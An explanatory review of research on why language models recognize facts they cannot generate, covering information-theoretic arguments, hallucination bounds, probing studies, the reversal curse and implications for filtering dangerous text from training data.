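# Can language models state facts they were never taught? Recognition, generation and filtered training data

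## What does it mean for a model to recognize a fact but not generate it?

A language model, the text-predicting system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, can often recognize a fact, by choosing it from a list or confirming it when a user states it, yet fail to generate the same fact in answer to an open question. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares this to the difference, long studied by psychologists, between picking a name from a list and remembering it without one. The difference matters because some developers now delete text on dangerous subjects before they train a model, hoping that it won't learn about them.

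### How a language model holds facts

A model works with tokens, which are words or shorter strings of characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, shows how this becomes question answering. A user enters the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a sign that an answer should come next. The token "Charles" comes out as very likely. The software adds it to the text and runs the model again, and now "Darwin" is the most probable token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

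P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". If the first token of the right answer is improbable, the whole answer is improbable, even if each later token is probable given the ones before it.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Each prediction incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks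 or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Weights that make "Charles Darwin" likely after certain words lower the penalty. At first, learning the fact consists only of acquiring such weights, since the procedure has no step that stores facts individually.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to make models follow instructions. Researchers also use it to teach models invented facts, because nobody can confidently say how often a real fact appeared in a modern training set.

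A model stores what it learns in either stage in its weights. Its context is the text it is currently processing. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the activity in the network, but not the weights. A model can therefore answer a question about a person who never appeared in its training data if the user pastes in that person's biography. To test what the weights store, researchers have to keep the answer out of the context.

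A chain of thought blurs the distinction between recognizing a fact and generating it. A chain of thought, also called thinking or reasoning, is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, and developers now train many models to produce it. Every token the model writes is added to its context, so once it has written down a fact, it can use that fact as if a user had supplied it. One might therefore expect written reasoning to reach answers that a direct reply does not.

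### One fact, three tests

Suppose a Norwegian composer named Hedda Brunvoll wrote a symphony called *Winter Ferries* (both are invented), and a few pages of a model's training text report this. A tester can check whether the model has learned the fact in three ways.

The model generates the fact if it correctly answers the open-ended question "What is the title of Hedda Brunvoll's symphony?" The title, "Winter Ferries", appears nowhere in the context, so the model has to assign a high enough probability to "Winter" and then to "Ferries", out of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

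In the multiple-choice test, the same question comes with four titles, including *Winter Ferries*, and the model only has to give the letter of the correct one. In the true-or-false test, the model judges whether the statement "*Winter Ferries* is a symphony by Brunvoll" is true. A model that succeeds at either test recognizes the fact. It doesn't have to reply in words, because a tester with access to its probabilities can check whether the correct option has a higher probability than the others.

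True-or-false judgments need some care. A model that agrees with everything would confirm every correct statement, so Davidson and colleagues pair each one with a false counterpart (that Brunvoll's symphony is *The Lime Kilns*, say) which the model has to reject. With the two kinds equally common, the score is

½ × P(accepts the true statement) + ½ × P(rejects the false one)

and constant agreement earns exactly one half, the same as a coin toss. The choice of false answers matters too. It is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". If three of the four titles on offer to Brunvoll's examinee were plainly those of pop songs, a model could find the symphony by elimination without any information about her. A correct choice can rest on the fact itself, on knowledge of neighbouring things, or on luck. An open question leaves less room for the second and third.

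### Four situations behind one wrong answer

When the model fails to answer the open-ended question, we can't tell why from its answer alone, but the cause determines whether the weights contain any knowledge of the fact to recover.

A model may have seen a fact in training and stored it in its weights, yet fail to produce it when asked, much as a person may be unable to recall a schoolteacher's name until somebody mentions it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) calls this a lost key, and uses "empty shelf" for a fact the model never stored. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the passage where it probably first saw the fact, cut off just before the answer. Evidence about lost keys comes from extraction studies, in which researchers ask about a trained fact in words unlike those of the training text, and from comparisons of the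 same model with and without a chain of thought.

The training text may also have stated the fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Similarly, a model that has read "Hedda Brunvoll composed *Winter Ferries*" might fail when asked who composed the symphony. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and their work on it is the evidence for this explanation.

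In another situation, no document states the fact, but other documents imply it. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Many pages give her birth year, 1989, and many name that year's winner, Camilo José Cela, but hardly any page would combine the two. Evans's own page now does, so the example no longer works for models trained on it. This is a two-hop question, because answering it requires joining two facts through a middle term, the year. If a model writes out the birth year before naming the winner, it joins the facts in context. If it gives the name at once, Evans calls that out-of-context reasoning, because the steps appear nowhere in the text. The relevant evidence comes from two-hop questions, models fine-tuned on scattered clues, and attempts to get models to work out knowledge that was removed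 from their training text or that postdates it.

Finally, perhaps no document states or implies the fact, as with what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant. The evidence here is mostly mathematical, because an experiment could find little except guesses. If a model reliably produces such a fact, the fact was most likely in its training text after all.

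Absent facts are facts that no training document states, and only the implied facts and the facts that nothing implies qualify. Lost keys and reversed statements concern text that the model did see, so a model that overcomes them has retrieved something rather than worked it out. Retrieval and inference are easy to confuse. Calderon and colleagues switch off the chain of thought when they test for encoding, because a model that reasons might infer or guess the answer. They also allow that the test may miss a fact the model has stored. If a model answers correctly only with thinking and shows no sign of having stored the fact, it may have inferred the fact or stored it undetected. To establish that a fact is absent, researchers have to control or search the training text, because the model's behaviour alone is not enough.

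### Derivable and arbitrary facts

Earlier theoretical work on why models make things up also distinguished facts that other text implies from facts that nothing implies. Kalai and Vempala contrast the sandwich example with the statement that 572 is less than 120,523. Perhaps no document ever compared those two numbers, but anyone who has learned how numbers are ordered can compare them. Kalai and Vempala call facts like this systematic and facts like the sandwich one arbitrary.

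An arbitrary fact is one that can't be worked out from other knowledge, so somebody has to observe it. Birthdays are the standard example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are 364 wrong dates for each person's one correct birthday. No pattern separates the correct date from the rest, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday, or any clue to it, will name the correct date about once in 365 tries. It will still pick the correct date from four options a quarter of the time, and judge a true-or-false statement about it correctly half the time. Recognition scores on facts absent from the training data are meaningful only when compared with these chance rates.

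Much of what people would like to know is neither arithmetic nor a birthday. A chemist who has measured a dozen related compounds cannot deduce how the thirteenth will behave, but can name some likely possibilities. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, make room for this by asking how probable an unstated claim is, given the training text D. Where that probability is close to 1, the text has already settled the matter. Where it is close to 0, the claim cannot be told apart from countless false ones. Between the two lies what they call the frontier, a set of candidate claims s that satisfy

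α ≤ P(s is true | D) ≤ β, with 0 < α ≤ β < 1

The text makes these candidates more plausible than arbitrary claims but does not settle which of them are true. A model that proposes them will therefore produce falsehoods along with discoveries. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for each discovery.

A derivable fact is one that follows from other facts or rules, or that they make likely. The term covers both the systematic facts and the true claims on this frontier. Whether a fact is derivable depends on what else the text contains. For example, the title of a symphony is as arbitrary as a birthday unless another document contains enough information to infer it.

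### Why developers' filters raise the question

Data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject before training starts. A filter can drop whole documents or, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes, only the tokens on that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) justifies filtering on the grounds that an attacker should find it much harder to extract knowledge that a model never learned in pretraining. The paper is mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

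Unlearning has the same aim, but it alters a model that has already trained on the unwanted text so that the model no longer shows the knowledge. In the terms above, a complete filter makes a fact absent, while unlearning leaves a lost key unless it erases the fact from the weights. Evidence about how easily an unlearned fact comes back therefore does not carry over to a filtered one. Real filters miss things, though, and a fact that survives in one overlooked document is not absent either. A filter also can't stop a user or a search tool from supplying the fact in the context.

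A filter is meant to remove dangerous facts from the training data but keep the related science, since a model without that science would be of little use. If a model can infer the removed facts from the remaining text, then filtering has not kept the knowledge from it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) illustrates this worry with a developer who removes every mention of a hazardous fact but leaves hints to it in, for instance, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

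The central question is whether a model that recognizes only facts related to the missing one can arrive at that fact by generating text.

A model that recognizes *Winter Ferries* as the title of Brunvoll's symphony could write down a dozen possible titles and stop at the one it accepts as correct. A model that lacks this fact has no stored answer to check its guesses against, so it has to infer the title from related facts, and whether it can do so depends on which facts it has. Suppose a filter has removed every sentence naming the symphony. According to one remaining page, Brunvoll's only symphony was first performed in Bergen on 3 March 1931, and according to another, the one new work played in Bergen that evening was *Winter Ferries*. The title follows from these two facts. If the remaining pages instead describe her teachers and her liking for brass, the model may pass many recognition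 tests about Brunvoll, but any title it gives for the symphony will still be arbitrary.

A model may have the two helpful pages in its training text but only recognize their contents. To work out the title, it would have to generate each of the related facts, which so far it could only confirm when someone else stated them, and also connect them.

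## Why is picking the right answer easier than producing it?

Picking an answer from a list takes less information than producing it, because whoever wrote the list has already excluded nearly every wrong answer. The difference is large enough that a model with only weak knowledge of a fact can do well on a multiple-choice test but almost never state the fact unaided.

### How much information each test demands

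Suppose there are 1,024 plausible titles for Hedda Brunvoll's symphony, of which only *Winter Ferries* is right. One bit of information halves a set of possibilities, so getting from 1,024 titles to one takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. A four-option question rules out 1,020 of the titles, which provides 8 of those bits and leaves only 2 for the model to supply.

Now suppose a model has picked up a little about the symphony, so that it gives the right title eight times the probability of each other title. If it answers by drawing titles in proportion to their probabilities, its chances are

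open question: 8 / (8 + 1,023) = 8/1,031 ≈ 0.8%

four options: 8 / (8 + 3) = 8/11 ≈ 73%

The model has the same knowledge in both cases. To have an even chance of answering correctly, it must give the right title three times the probability of each rival on the list, but 1,023 times on the open question. An advantage of eight to one, or 3 bits (2³ = 8), is therefore more than enough for the list but far less than the open question requires.

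The model that scored 73% on the multiple-choice version, where blind guessing would score 25%, gets the open question wrong 99 times in 100. A high multiple-choice score can therefore come from very weak knowledge.

If the software always outputs the model's most probable answer instead of drawing at random, the model in this example passes both tests, because no wrong title is more probable than the right one. Real models often give a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Suppose 20 of the wrong titles belong to better-known symphonies, and the model gives each of them twice the probability of *Winter Ferries*. It then always answers the open question with one of those 20. But if three wrong options are picked at random, about 94% of the time none of them is among the 20, and the model chooses correctly. If an examiner took the wrong options from those 20, the model would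 score zero.

### Drawing many answers and checking them

If one draw rarely gives the right title, a user can ask for more. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. When each draw independently has probability p of being right,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the model above, pass@k is about 7.5% with ten draws, 54% with 100 and more than 99.9% with 1,000. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured pass@k on factual questions with up to 100 draws and found that it rises when a model is allowed to think first.

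A high pass@k is weak evidence of knowledge, though. A model that gave all 1,024 titles the same probability would score 9% with 100 draws and 62% with 1,000, without having learned anything about the symphony. Scoring also requires an answer key, and a user without one couldn't tell which of the hundred titles was right.

That user needs a checker, which might accept 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. Out of every 1,031 draws, about 8 will be right and 1,023 wrong. The checker would accept 7.2 of the right ones and 102.3 of the wrong ones, so only about 6.6% of accepted answers would be right. Drawing more answers does not change that proportion. The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine (90% divided by 10%), but those odds start at 8 to 1,023. For half of the accepted answers to be right, a checker that still accepted 90% of right answers could accept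 only 0.7% of wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in computer programming. Their models wrote solutions until one passed a set of unit tests, which check a program's results on sample inputs against the expected ones. The researchers then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of tests. The weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some of these models were so unreliable that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong solutions that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero if a wrong solution lost more points than a correct one earned.

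Some fields have checkers that never accept a wrong answer, such as the programs that verify mathematical proofs, so a user can keep sampling answers from a model until one passes. For an arbitrary fact like the title of a symphony, the only comparable checker is a source that states it.

Besides being strict, the checker needs information that the generator lacks. If it uses only the probabilities from which the model draws its answers, it will rank the titles as the model already does. Drawing more answers then makes the checker more likely to select the model's most probable title, whether that title is right or wrong. Running the same checker twice also helps little, because it will probably accept a wrong title again if it accepted it the first time.

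### From checking to generating

To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect judge every candidate it might produce. Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about pretrained models. They begin with a set V of valid statements and a set E of plausible errors, and define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then reads, in its simplest form,

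rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of Is-It-Valid mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to generate errors. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, it has given them too little probability. A calibrated model must have put the missing probability on errors, apart from a small amount that the rejected valid statements can hold. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

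Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test, a mistake rate of one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

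The model that has partly learned the title of Brunvoll's symphony gives *Winter Ferries* a probability of 8/1,031, above the threshold of 1/1,023, and gives every other title a probability below it. It therefore makes no mistakes on the Is-It-Valid test, but still generates a wrong title 99% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because δ is about 99%, since the model gives less than 1% of its probability to a title that the training text always gives. A calibrated model that checks badly must also generate badly, but a model that checks well can still generate badly.

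Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor would lower the training penalty, further training should make roughly that adjustment. However, δ is a total over all prompts, so too little probability on statements about an obscure symphony can offset too much on statements about something else. The argument also applies only to text like the training text, and a user's question may look quite different. Later training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for preferred answers.

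For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, the theorem holds without δ, and the factor of 2 becomes 2(1 − 1/C). The factor is 1 for two options and 1.5 for four, and it approaches 2 as the number of options grows. This factor multiplies the lowest mistake rate that any model of the same type could achieve on the Is-It-Valid test with its best threshold. The same inability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore forces more errors when there are more options.

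The theorem also gives an estimate for arbitrary facts missing from the training text. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in a training set appear only once, roughly 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it still hasn't produced the fact.

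### Right answers that never come up

If a model is better at checking answers than generating them, its internal activity may contain knowledge that its answers do not show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such knowledge in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked the models about 1,700 questions on who somebody's spouse was, which company made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them against the correct one. For the 64% of questions where the exact reference answer did not come up, they added it to the sample by hand.

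They then scored every answer in the pool in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another, called P(True), was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For an internal score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the numbers inside the network as the model processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions, so it could not have memorised the facts in the test. To compare the scores, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher.

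The probe did better than every other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best alternative, which is the relative gain from ordering 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap varied widely by model and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Among the other scores, P(True) always beat the probability of generating the answer, so even without access to a model's internals, asking it to judge an answer was more informative than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer.

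One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" exactly the same score, 98%. Only the probe ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above all the wrong answers.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of the questions. An answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 1,000 draws only about four times in 100,000, so the model was giving these answers very little probability. Some of the 9% may be luck. A random ranking would put one right answer above four wrong ones one time in five, and some questions, like the one about the bus, had only a handful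 of distinct answers. But chance cannot easily explain the average advantage over all the pairs. A thousand failed attempts therefore do not establish that a fact is missing from a model's weights.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested what a user would gain from different ways of choosing among the 1,000 answers. The figures are averages over the three models.

| How the software chooses its answer | Questions right |
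|---|---|
| Takes the most probable token at each step, with no sampling | 21.2% |
| Takes the most frequent of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Takes the answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Takes the answer the probe ranks first | 23.7% |
| Does the same, after researchers add the true answer if it is missing | 32.0% |
| Uses a perfect judge of the 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

Choosing by the model's own probabilities adds about one percentage point, as expected from a checker with no information of its own. The probe has such information but adds only 2.5 points, because it can't select an answer that isn't in the pool. When the researchers add the missing answers, the gain is more than four times as large. The perfect judge's score shows that the probe also misses many right answers that are in the pool. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed some of those.

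### Do models check facts better than they produce them?

In many methods for improving language models, the model writes several answers, rates them, and then trains on the ones it rated highly. To measure whether this can work, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, take the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after filtering and subtract the accuracy of its unfiltered answers. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. If the gap is zero, the model's ratings did not improve accuracy.

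Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from pretrained models that had received no further training. On mathematics problems, most medium-sized and large models had a positive gap. On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model in the Qwen-2 family. The largest, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering raised that by at most 0.28 points. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a model can give a factual answer only if it learned the fact in training, and that if it did not, it also lacks the knowledge to check an answer.

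Their sudoku results show that an easily checked task does not always produce a gap either, because the model must still be able to do the checking. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid faster than they can solve one. But on 288 four-by-four puzzles, the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing from checking their own grids, while the 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 9% unaided, gained another 17 percentage points.

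Repeated filtering and retraining soon stopped helping. On the mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, for both large and small models. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models were giving their usual answers more reliably but losing some rare correct ones. Combining different kinds of check worked better, evidently because they did not all make the same mistakes. For the 72-billion-parameter model, no single check raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points, but keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7.

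Davidson and colleagues reach a different conclusion about facts. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. Every model learned to judge statements about a fact before it could state the fact itself, and for a time judgment was well above chance while generation was close to zero. We would expect this order from the arithmetic of bits, since a faint trace of a fact is enough to answer a true-or-false question. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while judgment declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

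They found a similar pattern in commercial models by asking about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The models could usually both state and confirm results for events that the web covers heavily, but could do neither for less covered events such as old lottery draws. The gap between confirming a result and stating it appeared for events with coverage between these extremes.

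Davidson and colleagues use this to explain the result on Natural Questions, arguing that its facts are so widely covered that models can produce them as well as they can judge them. That can only be part of the explanation, because the best of the Qwen-2 models still got most of the questions wrong. Either few of those facts were at the intermediate stage, or the two teams were measuring different things. I think the second matters more, given how the tests were designed. Davidson and colleagues show the model a correct answer and, separately, a wrong one that they have made up, whereas Song and colleagues have the model judge only answers it has written itself. The wrong answers it judges are therefore the ones it gives the highest probability, and there may be no right answer for it to judge.

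The table from *Inside-Out* fits this reading, since checking became much more useful once someone else supplied the missing answer. Models judge facts better than they produce them when the candidate answers come from someone else and the training text contained little about the fact. Most of this advantage disappears when the models must also produce the candidates.

Chance rates also affect how to interpret the gap between judging and stating facts. The smallest model in the GPT 5.4 family stated almost none of the facts correctly, largely because it refused to answer. It scored 39% on judging statements, below the 50% expected from guessing, but still had the largest gap between the two scores in its family.

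A model may also accept a statement because it is familiar, even if it is no longer true. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers to some of their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then stated only the new answer, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. The new training text did not state that the old answer was wrong.

### Likelihood as a third test

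A tester can look for recognition without asking any question, by measuring how probable a model finds a statement. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

A model choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 30. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) used this measure on a small model they had trained only on Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholarship until the early twentieth century. They wrote 92 openings about real events, 92 about invented events and 92 that attached an invented deed to a real event. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real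 history and 74.7 for invented history, a ratio of 2.39, or about 1.3 more bits per token for the invented openings. For the half-invented openings, the ratio was 4.24.

The scores for real and invented events overlap considerably. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen invented event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about three times in four, so perplexity is a poor guide to any single statement. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from knowledge of history. Chen and colleagues searched their training text and found that the full openings about real events appeared at most once, which they take as evidence that the model was combining what it had learned. But a phrase from one real opening, about a general marching out of Longxi, appeared 40 times, while a phrase from an invented one, about a campaign against the Arabs, never appeared.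 A model that had memorised only short phrases would also have given the real history a lower perplexity. Comparing sentences that differ only in the answer would better test whether the model had learned a particular fact.

The difference in perplexity was not reflected in what the model wrote. Chen and colleagues counted expressions of doubt, such as "not known" and "never heard of", and found them in 3.5% of replies to questions on unfamiliar matters and 8.3% of replies to questions on familiar ones, the reverse of what an honest scholar would do. The figures come from seven stages of a single training run, and the researchers regard the reversal as only suggestive. They think the model learned the habit from courtly prose, in which ministers call themselves foolish and ignorant before giving a confident answer, and used the formula where those ministers did.

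How a model generates text helps explain the silence. Perplexity measures how improbable the opening was, but once the opening is in the context, the model only has to predict what comes next. In the histories it was trained on, accounts of a marvel presented at court go on to describe the court's response. When an opening described an envoy returning from India with the art of flying, the model wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

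Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on seven other small models, four English and three Japanese. Six of the eight models had significantly lower perplexity on real history than on invented history, and the exceptions were the two smallest Japanese ones. None generated significantly more expressions of doubt about unfamiliar matters. Developers teach chatbots to admit ignorance when training them to answer users. None of the eight models had this training, so the result does not carry over directly to commercial systems. Among the English models, the largest, GPT-2 XL, separated real from invented history most clearly, but it completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion.

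## Why can a model trained on "A is B" often not answer with A?

Training on a sentence mostly improves a model's ability to continue that sentence in the order it was written. A model trained many times on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can usually answer what Barrington directed, but it usually gives the wrong name when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and tested it directly.

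### Facts taught in one order

To get facts that no model could have been trained on, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of imaginary celebrities, then paired them at random. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, because the researchers hoped the model would learn to reverse facts in general. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, which made 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and tested them with wordings that were not in the training set.

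The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well when the question followed the order of the training sentences. Given a description from the description-first set, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. Given a name from the name-first set, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time. This figure is lower partly because a long description has to match word for word. When the question reversed the training order, the model scored 0.1% on the description-first facts and 0.0% on the name-first ones.

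A model that scores zero could still have learned something, so the researchers also compared probabilities. They gave each model a description and measured the probability it assigned to the right name and to a random other name from the training set. Across twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes, they found no statistically significant difference. The right name was typically between 0.4 and 1.3 times as probable as the random one, and in eleven of the twelve runs the random name was slightly more probable. With only 30 facts, they could have missed a very small effect, but nothing suggests that training on "Barrington is the director" made "Barrington" a more likely answer to a question about the director.

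Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, switching from GPT-3 to Meta's Llama models, and enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents. They also replaced the material about celebrities with instructions for answering particular questions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, the models followed fewer than 7% of them, which the researchers attributed to chance.

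These results come from fine-tuning on small sets of invented facts, and pretraining might work differently. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from a separate team led by Roger Grosse, as described by Berglund and colleagues. Grosse's team estimated how much individual training texts influence the output of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model had to supply B after A, texts with A before B had far more influence than texts with B before A.

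### Film stars and their mothers

Berglund and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. The researchers then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. They asked ten times, in case it named a sibling, and counted the pair as a success if at least one answer was correct. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

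People often quote the two percentages together, but they have different denominators. GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so on those pairs it scored 100% at naming the parent and 33% at naming the child.

The test with real celebrities is less direct than the one with invented celebrities, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on. Web pages presumably name a star's mother far more often than an obscure woman's son, but some will do both. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran the test on the first Llama models, which had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child. In an online post about the work, Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can sometimes name Cruise under a different prompt. They expect more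 reliable failures with less famous actors whose surname differs from the parent's, since a shared surname gives away part of the answer.

### The same fact in context

These models can handle the logic of reversing a fact. They score close to 100% when the fact is in their context, even though they score zero when they must recall it from their weights. Berglund and colleagues put the training sentence into the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. The smallest version, with 350 million parameters, reversed all the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first ones, and the three larger versions made no mistakes.

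Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar contrast across several kinds of inference. Models could draw more varied conclusions from information in their context than from the same information learned through fine-tuning. In some cases, though, fine-tuned models did reverse a fact that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

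If the question mentions only the title *A Journey Through Time*, the model has to recall Barrington's name before it can write "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" in its chain of thought. The reversal would be trivial if the model could write that sentence first.

People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as when reciting the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as these models do.

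### Adding four options

Berglund and colleagues tested only generation and the probability of a name given a description. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, reused their invented celebrities and added multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models on a mixture of the name-first and description-first facts, without the celebrities who appeared in both orders, and asked about every fact in both directions and both formats. The three wrong options came from the same set of celebrities as the right one, so a model could not eliminate them as unfamiliar. These are the scores of LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters:

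| Test | Facts taught name first | Facts taught description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open question asking for the description | 94.4 | 4.9 |
| Open question asking for the name | 2.7 | 86.1 |
| Multiple choice asking for the description | 71.8% | 28.1% |
| Multiple choice asking for the name | 78.3% | 31.4% |

The open scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's reply, so a reply with the right first name and the wrong surname would earn 50. The multiple-choice scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing would earn 25%.

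The model shows the reversal curse when it has to generate the answer itself, but much less when it can choose from a list. For example, after training on text that puts Daphne Barrington's name before her description, it almost never produces her name when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Given four options, it picks her more than three times out of four.

With the description-first facts, by contrast, the model can usually name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when asked outright, but it does little better than guess when given four names that include the correct one, Uriah Hawthorne. This is odd because choosing among four names takes less information than producing one. The model handles the name-first facts well in the same format, so it isn't bad at multiple choice in general, but it fails to use what it learned from the description-first facts when it is shown the options.

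Other models show the same pattern. On multiple-choice questions asking for the name, the six models scored between 65% and 78% on name-first facts and between 22% and 31% on description-first facts, with LLaMA3-8B at the top of both ranges. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3 scored 95.8 on the open question about description-first facts but 26.7% on the multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues also found that models could use facts about invented novels in multiple choice only if the training sentences had put the title before the plot.

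### Starting from the name

To explain these results, Lin and colleagues propose that models have a bias towards starting from names. When asked about a person, a model starts with the names it is given and recalls what it can about each. This works for name-first facts, because the model has learned to go from "Daphne Barrington" to her description, which it can compare with the one in the question. It fails for description-first facts, because the model recalls nothing when it starts from "Uriah Hawthorne". The open question contains no names, so the model has to start from the description, as it learned to do for these facts.

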